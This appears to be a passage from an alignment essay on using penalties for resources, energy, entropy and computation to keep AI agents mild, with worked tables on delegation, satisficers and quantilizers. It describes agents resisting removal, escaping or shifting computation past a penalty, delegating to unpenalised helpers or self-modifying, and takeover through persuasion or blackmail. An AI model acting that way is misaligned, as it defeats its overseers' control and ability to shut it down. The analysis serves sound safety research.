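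Suppose F gives 1 unit for each night with enough light, for a maximum of 1,826 units over five years. Let G be r², where r is the lamp's resource use in megawatt-hours (MWh). The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Plan | Expected nights lit | Resources used (MWh) | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light the corner | 1,800 | 2 | 4 | 1,796 |
| Light it and keep a backup lamp | 1,820 | 3 | 9 | **1,811** |
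| Take over the power grid | 1,825 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −998,175 |

The street lamp gains enough from a backup lamp to justify the resources used, but not from taking over the power grid. The takeover adds only five nights, so the street lamp would do it only if the whole plan used less than about 3.7 MWh.

The five-year limit matters as much as G does. If the lamp counted nights for a trillion years, a plan that kept the corner lit on one more night in every billion would gain about 365,000 nights, and the lamp would use up to 600 MWh to carry it out. Over five years, the same plan would gain about two millionths of a night.

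If the city plans to remove the lamp after one year, the lamp stands to lose about 1,456 nights, so it would use up to 38 MWh to stay in place. That is enough to power a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, for more than 200 years. The engineer accepted this resistance, reasoning that somebody who tries to remove the lamp early is more likely to be hostile than authorized. A designer who wanted the lamp to accept removal would have to change F, for example by giving it full credit for nights after an authorized shutdown. A larger penalty for using resources would only reduce how hard the lamp resists.

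Still, the engineer has a good answer to the claim that the lamp must seize everything. Thorstad points out that even if very different agents pursue the same kinds of power, we can't infer how much of it they pursue. With F − G, the amount depends on what the lamp could gain and the resources it would have to use.

Another commenter compared the lamp to a person who wants something tasty to eat every day. Becoming dictator of the Earth would make good meals more certain, but there are far easier ways to get them. The commenter added that the comparison is weaker because some minds might find it much easier to take over the world, and others might badly underestimate the difficulty. The lamp chooses by its own estimates, so it will try to take over the grid if it wrongly estimates that this would take 3.5 MWh.

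### One more erg

According to Arbital, an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, for every outcome it can expect, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). Even an agent that wants only one pink car can meet this condition because, like the broomstick filling the cauldron, it may always be able to make success slightly more certain.

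A similar worry comes up in *safe questions to ask an oracle*, a LessWrong thread about AI systems that only answer questions. One commenter asked whether an oracle given the sum 1 + 1 might devote everything it could to looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Another replied that nobody would have a reason to build one like that, since people don't want near-infinite certainty about their answers. They don't, but a designer who rewards an oracle only for its probability of being right still encourages it to seek that certainty.

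A price on energy gives the agent a reason to stop using more, much as an effort cost stops the broomstick. Suppose success is worth 1 unit, failure is certain with no energy, and each kilowatt-hour makes failure ten times less likely. If energy is free, the agent always gains by using another kilowatt-hour. At a price of 0.001 units per kilowatt-hour, the third is worth buying because it lowers the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, a gain of 0.009 units. The fourth gains only 0.0009 units, so the agent stops at three. If the price were a thousand times lower, it would stop at six.

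The price limits the agent's energy use even if energy improves the odds much more slowly than this. A probability can't rise above 1, so energy can gain the agent at most 1 unit, and the agent will never use more than 1/λ kilowatt-hours. That is 1,000 at the higher price and a million at the lower one. The designer can calculate this limit without knowing how energy affects the odds, but needs to measure all the energy the agent uses.

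The limit also depends on a bounded reward. If an agent earns 1 unit of reward for every paperclip and each takes a kilowatt-hour to make, then with any constant penalty below 1 per kilowatt-hour, it will keep making paperclips until it runs out of energy or materials. A convex penalty like r² would stop it eventually, because each additional kilowatt-hour adds a larger penalty than the last.

The engineer called the lamp a satisficer, meaning an agent that settles for a good enough result. Arbital explains why settling is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success may paint one car and stop, or it may use a galaxy to raise the chance to 0.99999999. The lamp is safer in this case because the charge for resources makes the modest plan score higher. But the lamp is still a maximizer. It looks for the plan with the highest value of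 F − G, which includes looking for ways to use resources that G fails to count.

### Using energy and gaining it

A critic in the street lamp thread objected that a lamp trying to make G small could make money on the stock market and buy a generator, so that its thinking no longer cost anything. It would then take over the world to keep people from interfering with the generator. The engineer replied that "resources used" means all resources directed toward the goal, wherever they come from, and not just electricity from the city's supply. Money the lamp made on the stock market would still count against it when spent.

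One commenter was imagining a gross charge, which counts everything the agent uses, and the other a net charge, which subtracts what the agent gains. Suppose an action uses 5 units of energy and gains 50, and the charge is λ per unit. A gross charge lowers the agent's score by 5λ. If the charge is net, the agent's energy use is 5 − 50 = −45 units, so its score rises by 45λ. A penalty on signed power likewise gives robots credit for braking.

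Suppose also that the agent could spend the 50 units on something worth 100 units of reward. The table shows its score at two prices.

| Plan | Gross, λ = 1 | Gross, λ = 3 | Net, λ = 1 | Net, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 50 units and keep them | −5 | −15 | 45 | **135** |
| Gain 50 units and spend them | **45** | −65 | **95** | 85 |

Under a gross charge, tripling the rate λ stops the agent from acquiring energy. Under a net charge, the agent acquires energy at either rate, and the higher rate makes it hoard the energy instead of using it for the task. A designer who saw this agent gathering resources and raised λ to discourage it would make the problem worse.

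The gross charge therefore answers the generator objection, provided the lamp can recognize everything it directs toward its goal. The engineer admitted that this is hard to define in terms a machine can understand, but argued that a system able to plan such schemes must already understand cause and effect well enough. The critic then conceded that the idea sounded plausible, as long as the accounting also covered a copy of the lamp built to ignore resource costs. However, G also has to reflect the lamp's understanding of what it uses. In another comment, the engineer mentioned that the agent might tamper with the prices.

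Even a perfect gross charge leaves the lamp one reason to gather power: power can save effort later. Suppose the lamp could use 5 units now to take control of a switching station that would save it 1 unit on each of the next 1,826 nights. This would lower its total use by 1,821 units, so any charge per unit above zero gives it a reason to take control. A convex charge would change the size of the saving, but the lamp would still save. People buy washing machines for the same reason, and a lamp that bought a more efficient bulb would be harmless, but the charge gives the lamp the same kind of reason to take control of the switching station as to buy the bulb.

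### When taking resources pays for itself

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the pessimistic side. It models a universe divided into regions, where an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. The agent chooses the strategy that leads to the best final state. The paper calls a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it may need some resources up front but preserves them and produces more. One example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and later returns it.

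They prove that if the agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes resources from it whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

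In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximize the number of ones in certain regions, which don't include the region where humans live. If the humans' region has 1,000 bits and there are at least 1,000 zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns at least 999 of the humans' bits.

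The agent in this model incurs no penalty for using energy, because only the final state matters to it. Suppose we instead penalize the total energy it uses. The agent starts with no energy, and each zero it turns into a one is worth 10 units. If the penalty per unit of energy is constant and below 10, the agent still makes every flip it can and strips the region. Above 10, it flips nothing, so it leaves the region alone but does nothing useful. With the convex penalty E²/2, where E is the total energy used, the tenth flip adds 9.5 to the penalty and the eleventh would add 10.5, so the agent makes ten flips and needs to burn only ten bits.

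Under a net charge, the agent gains λ for every bit it burns, so for any positive λ it would burn the whole region, even if it had nothing left to flip.

So the theorems don't show that an agent charged for its gross resource use would strip the world of resources. A cheap lunch replaces the resources it uses, but the agent still incurs the charge for using them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a resource's value depends on what it costs to obtain and use. Having more options can't lower the best result an agent could achieve, provided that the old options keep their value and stay available at no extra cost.

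Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a superintelligent machine would leave human territory alone because taking it would use more resources than it gained. Each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other organisms on it hold about ten times that much energy. The argument is strong for an agent that always has a use for more energy. But a 100-watt lamp that runs for ten hours a night needs only 1 kilowatt-hour, which about two square meters of ordinary solar panels could supply. The sunlight on the rest of the planet would add almost nothing to F.

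### A limit of 100 kilowatt-hours

The oracle thread began when the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford University, asked for questions that people could safely ask an oracle. One commenter suggested a strict limit on energy use instead of a penalty for it, with each question beginning "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)." The word "gross" means that energy the oracle acquires does not offset the energy it consumes.

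The first critic to reply argued that, strictly speaking, nothing consumes energy. Energy only changes form and spreads out, so somebody has to decide where the oracle's consumption ends. The critic said every simple rule either leaves obvious loopholes or makes the oracle accountable for a huge share of all the energy its actions will ever affect. Elsewhere in the thread, commenters imagined asking an oracle whether it would use more than 10²⁷ atoms to answer a question. It might say yes even for the simplest sum if it counted the sun as an indirect source of its power.

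An electricity meter on the oracle's computer answers the strict version of this objection, because it measures something definite, whatever physicists mean by energy. The commenter who proposed the limit also argued that an oracle could answer many questions using only computing power, which is easy to ration. A timer is enough to check that the oracle has kept to the limit, since a computer that can draw at most 1 kilowatt can't use more than 100 kWh in 100 hours. This answers another objection, that checking the limit also takes energy, as does checking the check, and so on without end.

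The difficulty returns when people act on the oracle's answer. If someone makes one extra tonne of aluminum because of it, the smelter uses roughly 14,000 kWh. Counting that energy would rule out many useful answers. Ignoring it would mean counting only the electricity used to compute an answer, even if the answer tricked somebody into starting a war. No boundary between these two separates good advice from manipulation, because both work by getting other people to use energy.

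One proposal on LessWrong constrains an oracle in several ways. Its goals would cover only the next hour, and it could send out only a fixed number of bits. Apart from that output, its allotted energy and a little stray radiation, it would have no influence outside a small region of space. This is probably safer than an energy budget alone, but the energy limit contributes little to that safety. The output limit, not the energy limit, prevents the oracle from sending thousands of messages, since each would take almost no energy.

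### Penalties on added energy and entropy

A later LessWrong discussion considered penalizing an agent for the extra energy that people and machines use because of its actions, or for the extra entropy those actions produce. Entropy is a physical measure of disorder that increases as useful energy turns into waste heat. Penalizing entropy avoids one problem with the word "consumed," since total energy never changes but total entropy does.

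A critic answered that a penalty large enough to prevent disaster might also lead the agent to turn off the stars, because they produce so much entropy. The obvious fix, as in relative reachability, is to compare the outcome with doing nothing and give no credit for producing less entropy than that. But the agent can then use what the critic called "entropy offsets," canceling the entropy it adds by preventing entropy elsewhere.

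The same thing can happen with energy. Suppose a lamp uses 2 MWh, and a nearby factory would use 1,000 MWh over the same period. The lamp can shut the factory down with 1 MWh of effort. It could then run its own 900 MWh project. The table shows the charge for each plan at λ = 1.

| Plan | Change in total use (MWh) | Charge with credit | Charge without credit | Gross charge on the lamp's own use |
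|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the lamp | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Run it and shut the factory | −997 | −997 | 0 | 3 |
| Run it, shut the factory and do the project | −97 | −97 | 0 | 903 |

With credit, the lamp's best plan is to shut down the factory and do nothing else. Without credit, shutting down the factory still saves the lamp 2 units and reduces the project's charge to zero. Only the gross charge on the lamp's own use gives it no reason to touch the factory. One could try charging the agent only for changes it causes, but this requires a model of which changes would have happened anyway. The critic expected each such repair to leave another gap, which an agent searching for plans with low charges would tend to find.

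*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, another LessWrong post, defends a different form of the idea. The strawberry problem, posed by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to get a powerful AI system to make two strawberries that are identical at the level of their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. The post proposes keeping the rate of entropy production in the region around the system within a small amount, δ, of what it would be if the system did nothing.

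This limit works in both directions, so it forbids switching off stars or factories as well as starting large projects. The lamp could still keep the region's total unchanged by shutting down a factory and using exactly as much energy, at the same rate, on its own project. A designer could apply the limit separately to every building, but would then need to predict how much energy each one would otherwise have used. A limit per second also doesn't restrict how long a plan lasts. If δ allows the heat from 1 extra kilowatt, the system can use an extra 100 kWh in a little over four days and about 8,800 kWh in a year.

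A commenter objected that chaos complicates the comparison with doing nothing, because even a small action can change the weather weeks later, and a storm involves far more energy than any strawberry. The reply was that the system needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. This seems right as far as the weather goes. An action that is as likely to weaken a storm as to strengthen it barely changes expected entropy, so it would barely count toward a limit on the difference in expected entropy between acting and doing nothing. It would still incur a penalty on the expected size of the difference, since a weaker storm and a stronger one would both count.

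The post also suggests monitoring the entropy a system produces while it searches for a plan, because this limits how many possibilities the system can examine on any kind of computer. The limit is very loose. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a budget of 100 kWh allows up to about 10²⁹ erasures. The post acknowledges that today's computers are many orders of magnitude less efficient. A meter would stop them long before they reached that number, but a more efficient computer could do far more computation within the same budget.

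### Large changes for little energy

The defense of the entropy limit depends on a conjecture in the same post that economically useful tasks take far less entropy than an existential disaster. If that is true, a designer could set a budget that allows all the useful work and none of the disasters. The commenter who proposed the 100 kWh limit made a similar assumption in answering an objection, saying that a limit on the oracle's total energy use also limits how much it can reorganize.

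A small energy budget often limits the harm an agent can do through purely physical work. An agent can't move a mountain with 100 kWh, and it would have to fill many buckets to flood a workshop. But 100 kWh would also run a human brain for about seven months, long enough for a person to do a lot of damage by writing letters. The request that deleted the database at PocketOS took far less energy than an evening of street lighting. Critics in both threads raised this objection, and one added that the agent could use its 100 kWh to create a new entity to do the rest.

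The conjecture is more plausible if the budget counts everything that follows from the agent's actions. A one-megaton nuclear explosion releases more than a billion kilowatt-hours, so a forged message that started a nuclear war would exceed almost any budget. But the budget would then have to count the aluminum smelter's energy use as well. The designer could raise the budget to allow useful industry, but an agent could use the larger allowance for something else.

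A takeover might not show up even in a complete account of the world's energy. If an agent gained control of a country by persuading officials, stealing passwords or blackmailing a general, the same factories and street lamps could go on drawing the same current. Changing who gives the orders would take only the energy needed to send some messages.

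## An agent charged for thinking, and the option to delegate

Sending the messages that would put an agent in charge of a country takes very little energy, but working out what to send might take a lot of thought. An agent whose objective penalizes computation might therefore never find such a plan. Megan Kinniment, an AI safety researcher, explores this possibility in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the same world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. A designer can therefore write an objective that refers to the agent's thinking, just as it might refer to cars or street lamps.

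Penalties for thinking already exist. In adaptive computation time, a neural network decides after each step whether to continue computing, and training penalizes it for the time it takes. Some developers similarly penalize language models for the tokens they use. Kinniment hopes that a penalty on thinking would produce mild optimization, because the agent would stop looking for better plans once it had one that was good enough.

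### Tickets from a slot machine

Kinniment illustrates the idea with a slot machine that sells tickets for c each. Each ticket has a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the highest. Each ticket stands for a plan, its number for how well the plan would do the task, and c for the thinking it takes to evaluate one more plan.

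Suppose the best ticket so far is x. The next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

(1 − x)² / 2

Another ticket is worth buying only while this gain is larger than c, so the player should stop as soon as a ticket reaches

1 − √(2c)

If tickets are free, the player should keep going until they get a perfect 1. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, they shouldn't buy any. The table shows three prices in between.

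| Cost per ticket | Stop at | Tickets bought, on average | Best ticket, on average | Score after costs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When each ticket costs 0.02, the player stops at the first one above 0.8. One ticket in five is that good, so the player buys five on average and spends 0.1. The threshold comes from maximizing a score that subtracts this spending, although the player may seem to be settling for a good enough ticket.

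The threshold also rises as the agent gets more efficient at evaluating plans. If it learns to evaluate them with a sixteenth of the computation, its penalty per plan falls from 0.08 to 0.005 and its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9. To keep the search as mild as before, the designer would have to raise the penalty per unit of computation sixteenfold.

Stopping early makes the agent safer if sweeping plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is sweeping, and these plans score higher than all the others. An agent that examined 10,000 plans and took the best would almost certainly choose a sweeping one. An agent that stops at 0.6 accepts 40% of the plans it examines, so the plan it chooses has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sweeping.

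But they may not be rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents that don't maximize can also tend to keep their options open. One of its examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and in four of them the best ending requires staying alive. An agent that picks an ending at random also stays alive two times in three. By the same reasoning, if most good enough plans begin with getting money or access to other systems, an agent that takes the first good enough plan will probably begin that way too. The paper's result holds for most settings of an agent's goals, so a particular agent may be an exception.

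A capable planner also starts with the plan that looks most promising, rather than one chosen at random. If that plan is sweeping, a charge for thinking gives the planner a reason to carry it out without considering others.

### A flawed charge that partly protects itself

Kinniment doubts that anyone could write a loophole-free charge on thinking. In her main example, the agent can move some of its computation to a place the charge doesn't cover. This plan would score extremely well, since the agent could then think as much as it liked and be charged less. But the agent has to find the plan first, and the charge applies to that search. If many ordinary plans are good enough, the agent will probably accept one of them before it finds the loophole. Even a poor charge therefore gives the agent less reason to look for flaws, including flaws in the charge itself.

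She also points out the weakness of this protection: the agent gets another chance to escape at every decision. In the next table, which uses the slot machine again, one plan in 1,000 is an escape, and escapes score higher than all other plans.

| Cost per plan examined | Chance of escape per decision | Within 100 decisions | Within 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
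| 0.02 | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.08 | 0.25% | 22% | 92% |

To keep the risk at or below 1% over 1,000 decisions, fewer than about four plans in a million could be escapes, even at the highest of these costs. If escapes are more common than that, Kinniment suggests that the designer might limit the number of decisions or find another way to keep the agent mild.

Once the agent has fully escaped, it is no longer charged for thinking, so at the next decision it goes back to searching for the best plan. A partial escape can lead to a full one. If an agent charged 0.08 per plan moves three quarters of its computation elsewhere, the charge falls to 0.02, and the agent's chance of finding another escape at each decision doubles. Kinniment warns that this cycle could make an agent's behavior change abruptly when a designer adjusts the charge or when the agent learns that some action would bring a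 larger reward.

The table also assumes that the agent never deliberately looks for an escape. At a cost of 0.08 per draw, an escape would raise the agent's average score on every later decision from 0.6 to nearly 1, a gain of about 0.4. Finding one takes 1,000 draws on average, which cost 80 units. With 100 decisions ahead, the agent would gain only about 40 units from an escape, less than the search costs. With 1,000 ahead, it would gain about 400, so it does best to start looking right away. The protection is therefore much weaker for an agent that plans far ahead and knows that escapes exist.

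A charge on thinking can also make an agent give up. Kinniment imagines an agent that must solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. If the puzzles are fairly easy, the agent reaches a point where the charge for more checking exceeds what it could gain. It then does best to stop computing, perhaps by turning itself off, which a designer might welcome. If the puzzles are very hard or the charge is very high, the agent does best not to compute at all, so it neglects the task from the start.

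A practical charge would probably cover both the search for a plan and the computation needed to carry it out. It would then affect which plan scores best as well as how long the agent searches. Suppose an agent can tidy a database by checking each record or by deleting every record older than a year. Checking takes far more computation, so a charge high enough to limit the search might also favor deletion. Kinniment suggests choosing systems in which all plans take about the same computation to carry out, but thinks a charge would still favor simple plans because they take less computation to think through. She doesn't expect a straightforward version of her idea to make real agents reliably mild, though she considers the general direction promising.

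### What makes thinking costly for people

Kinniment compares her agent to people, who also settle for options that are good enough when choosing takes effort. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews research on that question. Much of this research uses the N-back task, in which people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The task gets harder as N increases. People give up money, and even choose physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels.

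One explanation of mental effort is that the brain uses the same limited resources for many tasks. Concentrating on one task means giving up others, even if the only alternative is daydreaming, and the feeling of effort reflects that loss. Another is that effort grows with the amount of information needed to get from initial expectations to a decision. For example, picking one of eight equally likely responses takes three bits, while picking one of two takes one. A third is that demanding thought requires patterns of brain activity that take extra energy to reach and maintain.

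Otto and colleagues don't choose among the three explanations. Some evidence fits the first better than the second, since people prefer tasks that require updating memory often to tasks that require holding the same information for longer. The explanations also overlap, because processing information takes energy.

The feeling of effort is a poor measure of computation. Seeing and balancing take a lot of processing but feel effortless, and people absorbed in a difficult activity may hardly notice any effort. The same task can feel more or less demanding depending on the context. Energy use doesn't easily explain the feeling either, because only about 4% of the body's energy goes to brain activity that varies with mental demand. The brain uses about 20% in total, but roughly four fifths of that maintains its baseline state.

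The research supports Kinniment's claim that agents will think less if they find thinking effortful. But if the first explanation is right, thinking feels effortful to people because each has only one brain to divide among many tasks. An AI system that can run extra copies of itself doesn't have this limit. Even people often avoid hard mental work by giving it to someone else.

### Handing the work to a helper

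Suppose a job is worth R units of reward and takes the agent E units of effort. The agent can also build a helper, which takes K units of effort, but the helper's work is worth q units less. If the agent pays only for its own effort, its score is R − λE when it does the job itself and R − q − λK when it delegates. It delegates when

λ(E − K) > q

If E is 100, K is 20 and q is 4, delegation saves 80 units of effort and loses 4 units of reward, so the agent delegates once λ passes 0.05. Whenever building the helper takes less effort than doing the job, raising λ makes delegation more attractive.

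The table gives the agent's scores for a job worth 30 units. The scores in the last column also include a deduction for the helper's effort, which is the same 100 units the agent would have needed.

| λ | Do the job | Delegate, helper's effort free | Delegate, helper's effort charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −20 | 16 | −34 |
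| 2 | −170 | −14 | −214 |

Without a helper, the agent would do nothing once λ passed 0.3. With a helper whose effort isn't penalized, it gets the job done until λ reaches 1.3. A designer who raises λ from 0.02 to 0.5 to make the agent idle gets an agent that delegates instead. The agent looks more conservative because it uses much less effort, but the helper may search as hard as it can for the best way to do the job.

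Building a capable helper might take far more than 20 units of effort, but the agent has to do it only once. If a helper takes 2,000 units to build and then does 100 jobs, that is 20 units per job, and delegation is again the better choice once λ exceeds 0.05. An agent that cares only about its current job would never use 2,000 units to save 100. Agents that expect to have work for a long time have the most reason to build a helper.

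A commenter under Kinniment's post raised this objection, asking whether the agent would build a copy of itself that didn't have to think efficiently. The copy could do the job as well as the original, so q would be close to zero and delegation would be worthwhile at almost any charge for thinking. Kinniment replied that her argument about self-protection was meant for such cases, since an agent that searches less is less likely to decide to build a successor.

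The reply works better for obscure loopholes than for delegation, which a capable agent would hardly have to search for. *AOrchestra* (2026), a method for coordinating several AI agents, gives the main agent three basic kinds of action: acting for itself, handing a subtask to another agent, and finishing. Delegation is always one of that agent's options, so finding it is not a one-in-1,000 chance.

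### Charging for the helper's effort

If the agent also pays for the helper's effort, H, it delegates only when

λ(E − K − H) > q

When the helper needs 100 units, as in the last column of the table, the left side is negative and the agent never delegates. If the helper needs only 50 units, the agent delegates once λ passes about 0.13. Delegating then reduces total effort, rather than just shifting it to a helper whose effort isn't counted.

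Some developers penalize the use of helpers in this way. The coordinating model in *COLLATOR* (2026) earns a smaller bonus as its helpers use more tokens, weighted by the capacity of the model that produces them. The bonus shrinks only while this weighted total is between a lower and an upper limit, so tokens beyond the upper limit apparently don't reduce it further, as with DeepSeek's cap on its token penalty. *AOrchestra* lets the designer subtract λ × cost from the chance of success, where the cost may include tokens, tool calls, waiting time or money.

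For its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead limited what it calls critical steps, which count the main agent's steps plus those of the longest-running helper at each stage of a task. If the main agent does a 1,500-step job alone, it uses 1,500 critical steps. If it spends one step launching 100 helpers that each take 15 steps, the total is 16, although the helpers together still do 1,500 steps of work. Moonshot wanted the system to finish sooner, and critical steps are a good measure of that. They are a poor limit on total work, because in this example they leave out the steps of 99 of the 100 helpers.

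According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 can launch up to 100 helpers, and its training added rewards for working in parallel and for finishing subtasks. Moonshot therefore rewarded the model for delegating during at least part of its training.

A developer who runs all the helpers can count their tokens. This gets harder if an agent can rent a computer elsewhere, leave an ordinary program running for years or persuade a person to do the work. Kinniment says a good charge would have to cover thinking the agent hands to others or to its successors, but not all future human thinking. If an agent answers a student's question and the student then thinks about the answer, the agent probably shouldn't be charged for the student's thinking. If it persuades an engineer to design a successor, it probably should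 be charged for the engineer's. In both cases the agent only sends a person some text. The same problem arose for the oracle's energy budget with the aluminum smelter.

Arbital gives the even simpler example of a thermostat, which optimizes on its builder's behalf by keeping part of the world at a particular temperature. A rule against building optimizers has to draw a line between thermostats and powerful AI systems, and many useful programs fall in between. The commenter under Kinniment's post thought one could perhaps require every agent that the first one helps create to think efficiently too. The commenter guessed that this might be safe, but it would be hard to specify and might make the system less capable.

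### Satisficers and quantilizers

A designer could instead build an agent whose way of choosing is mild in itself, such as a satisficer that accepts any plan above a threshold. Arbital objects that this mildness is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable," because a satisficer would accept other ways of choosing as well as its own. If it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer probably counts as a good enough plan. The change could be small, since at many points in its thinking, taking the top item on a list is as easy as taking any good item. Arbital concludes that a definition of mildness should rule out building a second system that optimizes hard, even if doing so takes the first system very little effort, but could allow building one that is just as mild.

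Kinniment suggests that her agent might not have this problem. It is a maximizer whose objective includes a penalty for thinking, so it has no separate mild way of choosing that it could abandon. That seems right about its objective, but the agent's mildness depends on its thinking still being penalized. If the objective penalizes only the agent's own computation, the agent can keep that objective and still build a helper whose computation isn't penalized.

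A quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, is meant to be more stable. In a simple version, it starts from a range of actions with known probabilities, ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes any particular action at most 100 times as likely as it was at the start. If the starting probability of building a dangerous helper was one in a million, the quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however highly it ranks that action. A satisficer has no such limit, because it may pick the same acceptable plan every time.

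The slot machine player behaves like a quantilizer only because tickets cost money. With a threshold of 0.9, the player ends up with a random ticket from the top 10%. An agent that escapes the charge for thinking stops behaving this way, whereas a true quantilizer picks at random even when there is no charge.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely safe, but someone still has to estimate the expected harm and decide how much risk to accept. The expected harm depends on the starting probabilities. If these come from records of AI agents that routinely launch helpers, the quantilizer will often launch them too. Small risks also add up over many decisions, as they do for Kinniment's agent. Arbital adds that a quantilizer may not achieve very good long-term outcomes if they are improbable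 to begin with.

### The case against robust laziness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the website If Anyone Builds It, argue that a lazy person who sees a reasonable chance to create a hard-working servant will take it, because the servant can then do all the work forever. This is the delegation inequality applied to a long series of jobs. Their shorter answer, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI system wouldn't mind modifying itself to "cure" its laziness if that took little enough effort. Self-modification is the case where K is small and the helper is the agent's later self.

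They also say that an AI system need not dislike work for this to happen. If it does whatever gets the job done, building a harder-working helper may be about as easy as any other way. In the inequality, E and K are then roughly equal and q is close to zero, so the system is nearly indifferent. Nothing in its objective prevents it from building the helper, though this is weaker than a motive to build one.

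The argument is valid for an agent that fits its assumptions, but there are two good objections to those assumptions. First, a charge covering the helper's effort would remove much of the motive to delegate, though nobody knows how to write such a charge for a system that can act freely in the world. Second, the helper may be hard to trust, because an AI system that builds something more powerful than itself faces its own version of the alignment problem. If the job is worth 30 units and there is an even chance that the helper will pursue something else entirely, q is at least 15 and delegation is worthwhile only once λ exceeds about 0.19. If the helper might also destroy other things the system cares about, q could be much larger. The risk is less of a deterrent when the helper is nearly a copy of the system, or when the system has already worked out how to align its successors.

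Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international project that trains an AI system in many environments and penalizes it for doing too much, trying too hard or persisting for too long. They expect the result to be "something like a surface patch." The system would talk like a lazy person and turn down some temptations to build dangerous servants. But they doubt that the laziness would last as the system became capable of curing cancer and began to reflect on itself and change itself. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder."

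The ticket example and the delegation inequality show which choice scores best under a given objective. They do not support this prediction, which is about the objective or habits that training would produce, so a reader can accept the delegation argument and still doubt the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the prediction as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and say their comparisons with lazy people only simplify a reason that is harder to convey.

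Some evidence from current models suggests that a model trained to limit its reasoning can keep doing so when it no longer has to. The *Kimi K2.5* technical report describes models that, after training under rigid token budgets, cut their reasoning short on hard problems even when more tokens were available. Moonshot's remedy was to alternate between training with a budget and training without it. In the budgeted phase, on problems where the model already did well enough, a right answer earned full reward only if it stayed within the budget. When Moonshot applied this method to an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, its outputs became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss in performance. A model trained this way only on mathematics and programming also wrote less on tests of science and general knowledge.

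These habits lasted longer and spread further than a surface patch probably would. But they are habits of writing less, in systems far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and a model that writes less may still readily launch 100 helpers. Moonshot's remedy also somewhat supports another of their predictions, that companies won't build lazy AI systems because such systems are less profitable. Companies do penalize effort, but when the resulting laziness hurt performance on hard problems, Moonshot treated it as a defect and trained it away.

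Another reply is that a system's wants may be too modest to require a powerful helper. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that the unintended wants of AI systems will take few resources to satisfy. For example, a system might want high scores from whatever grades its work, without caring whether it influences later models. Its developers could give it those scores using almost no resources. Such a system would gain little by building a harder-working mind, whether its own penalty for effort was large or small. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention the argument that a single unsatisfied preference can drive a system to do more, even if it is content in most respects. If the system also had one want without any natural limit, the delegation inequality would still apply to that want.
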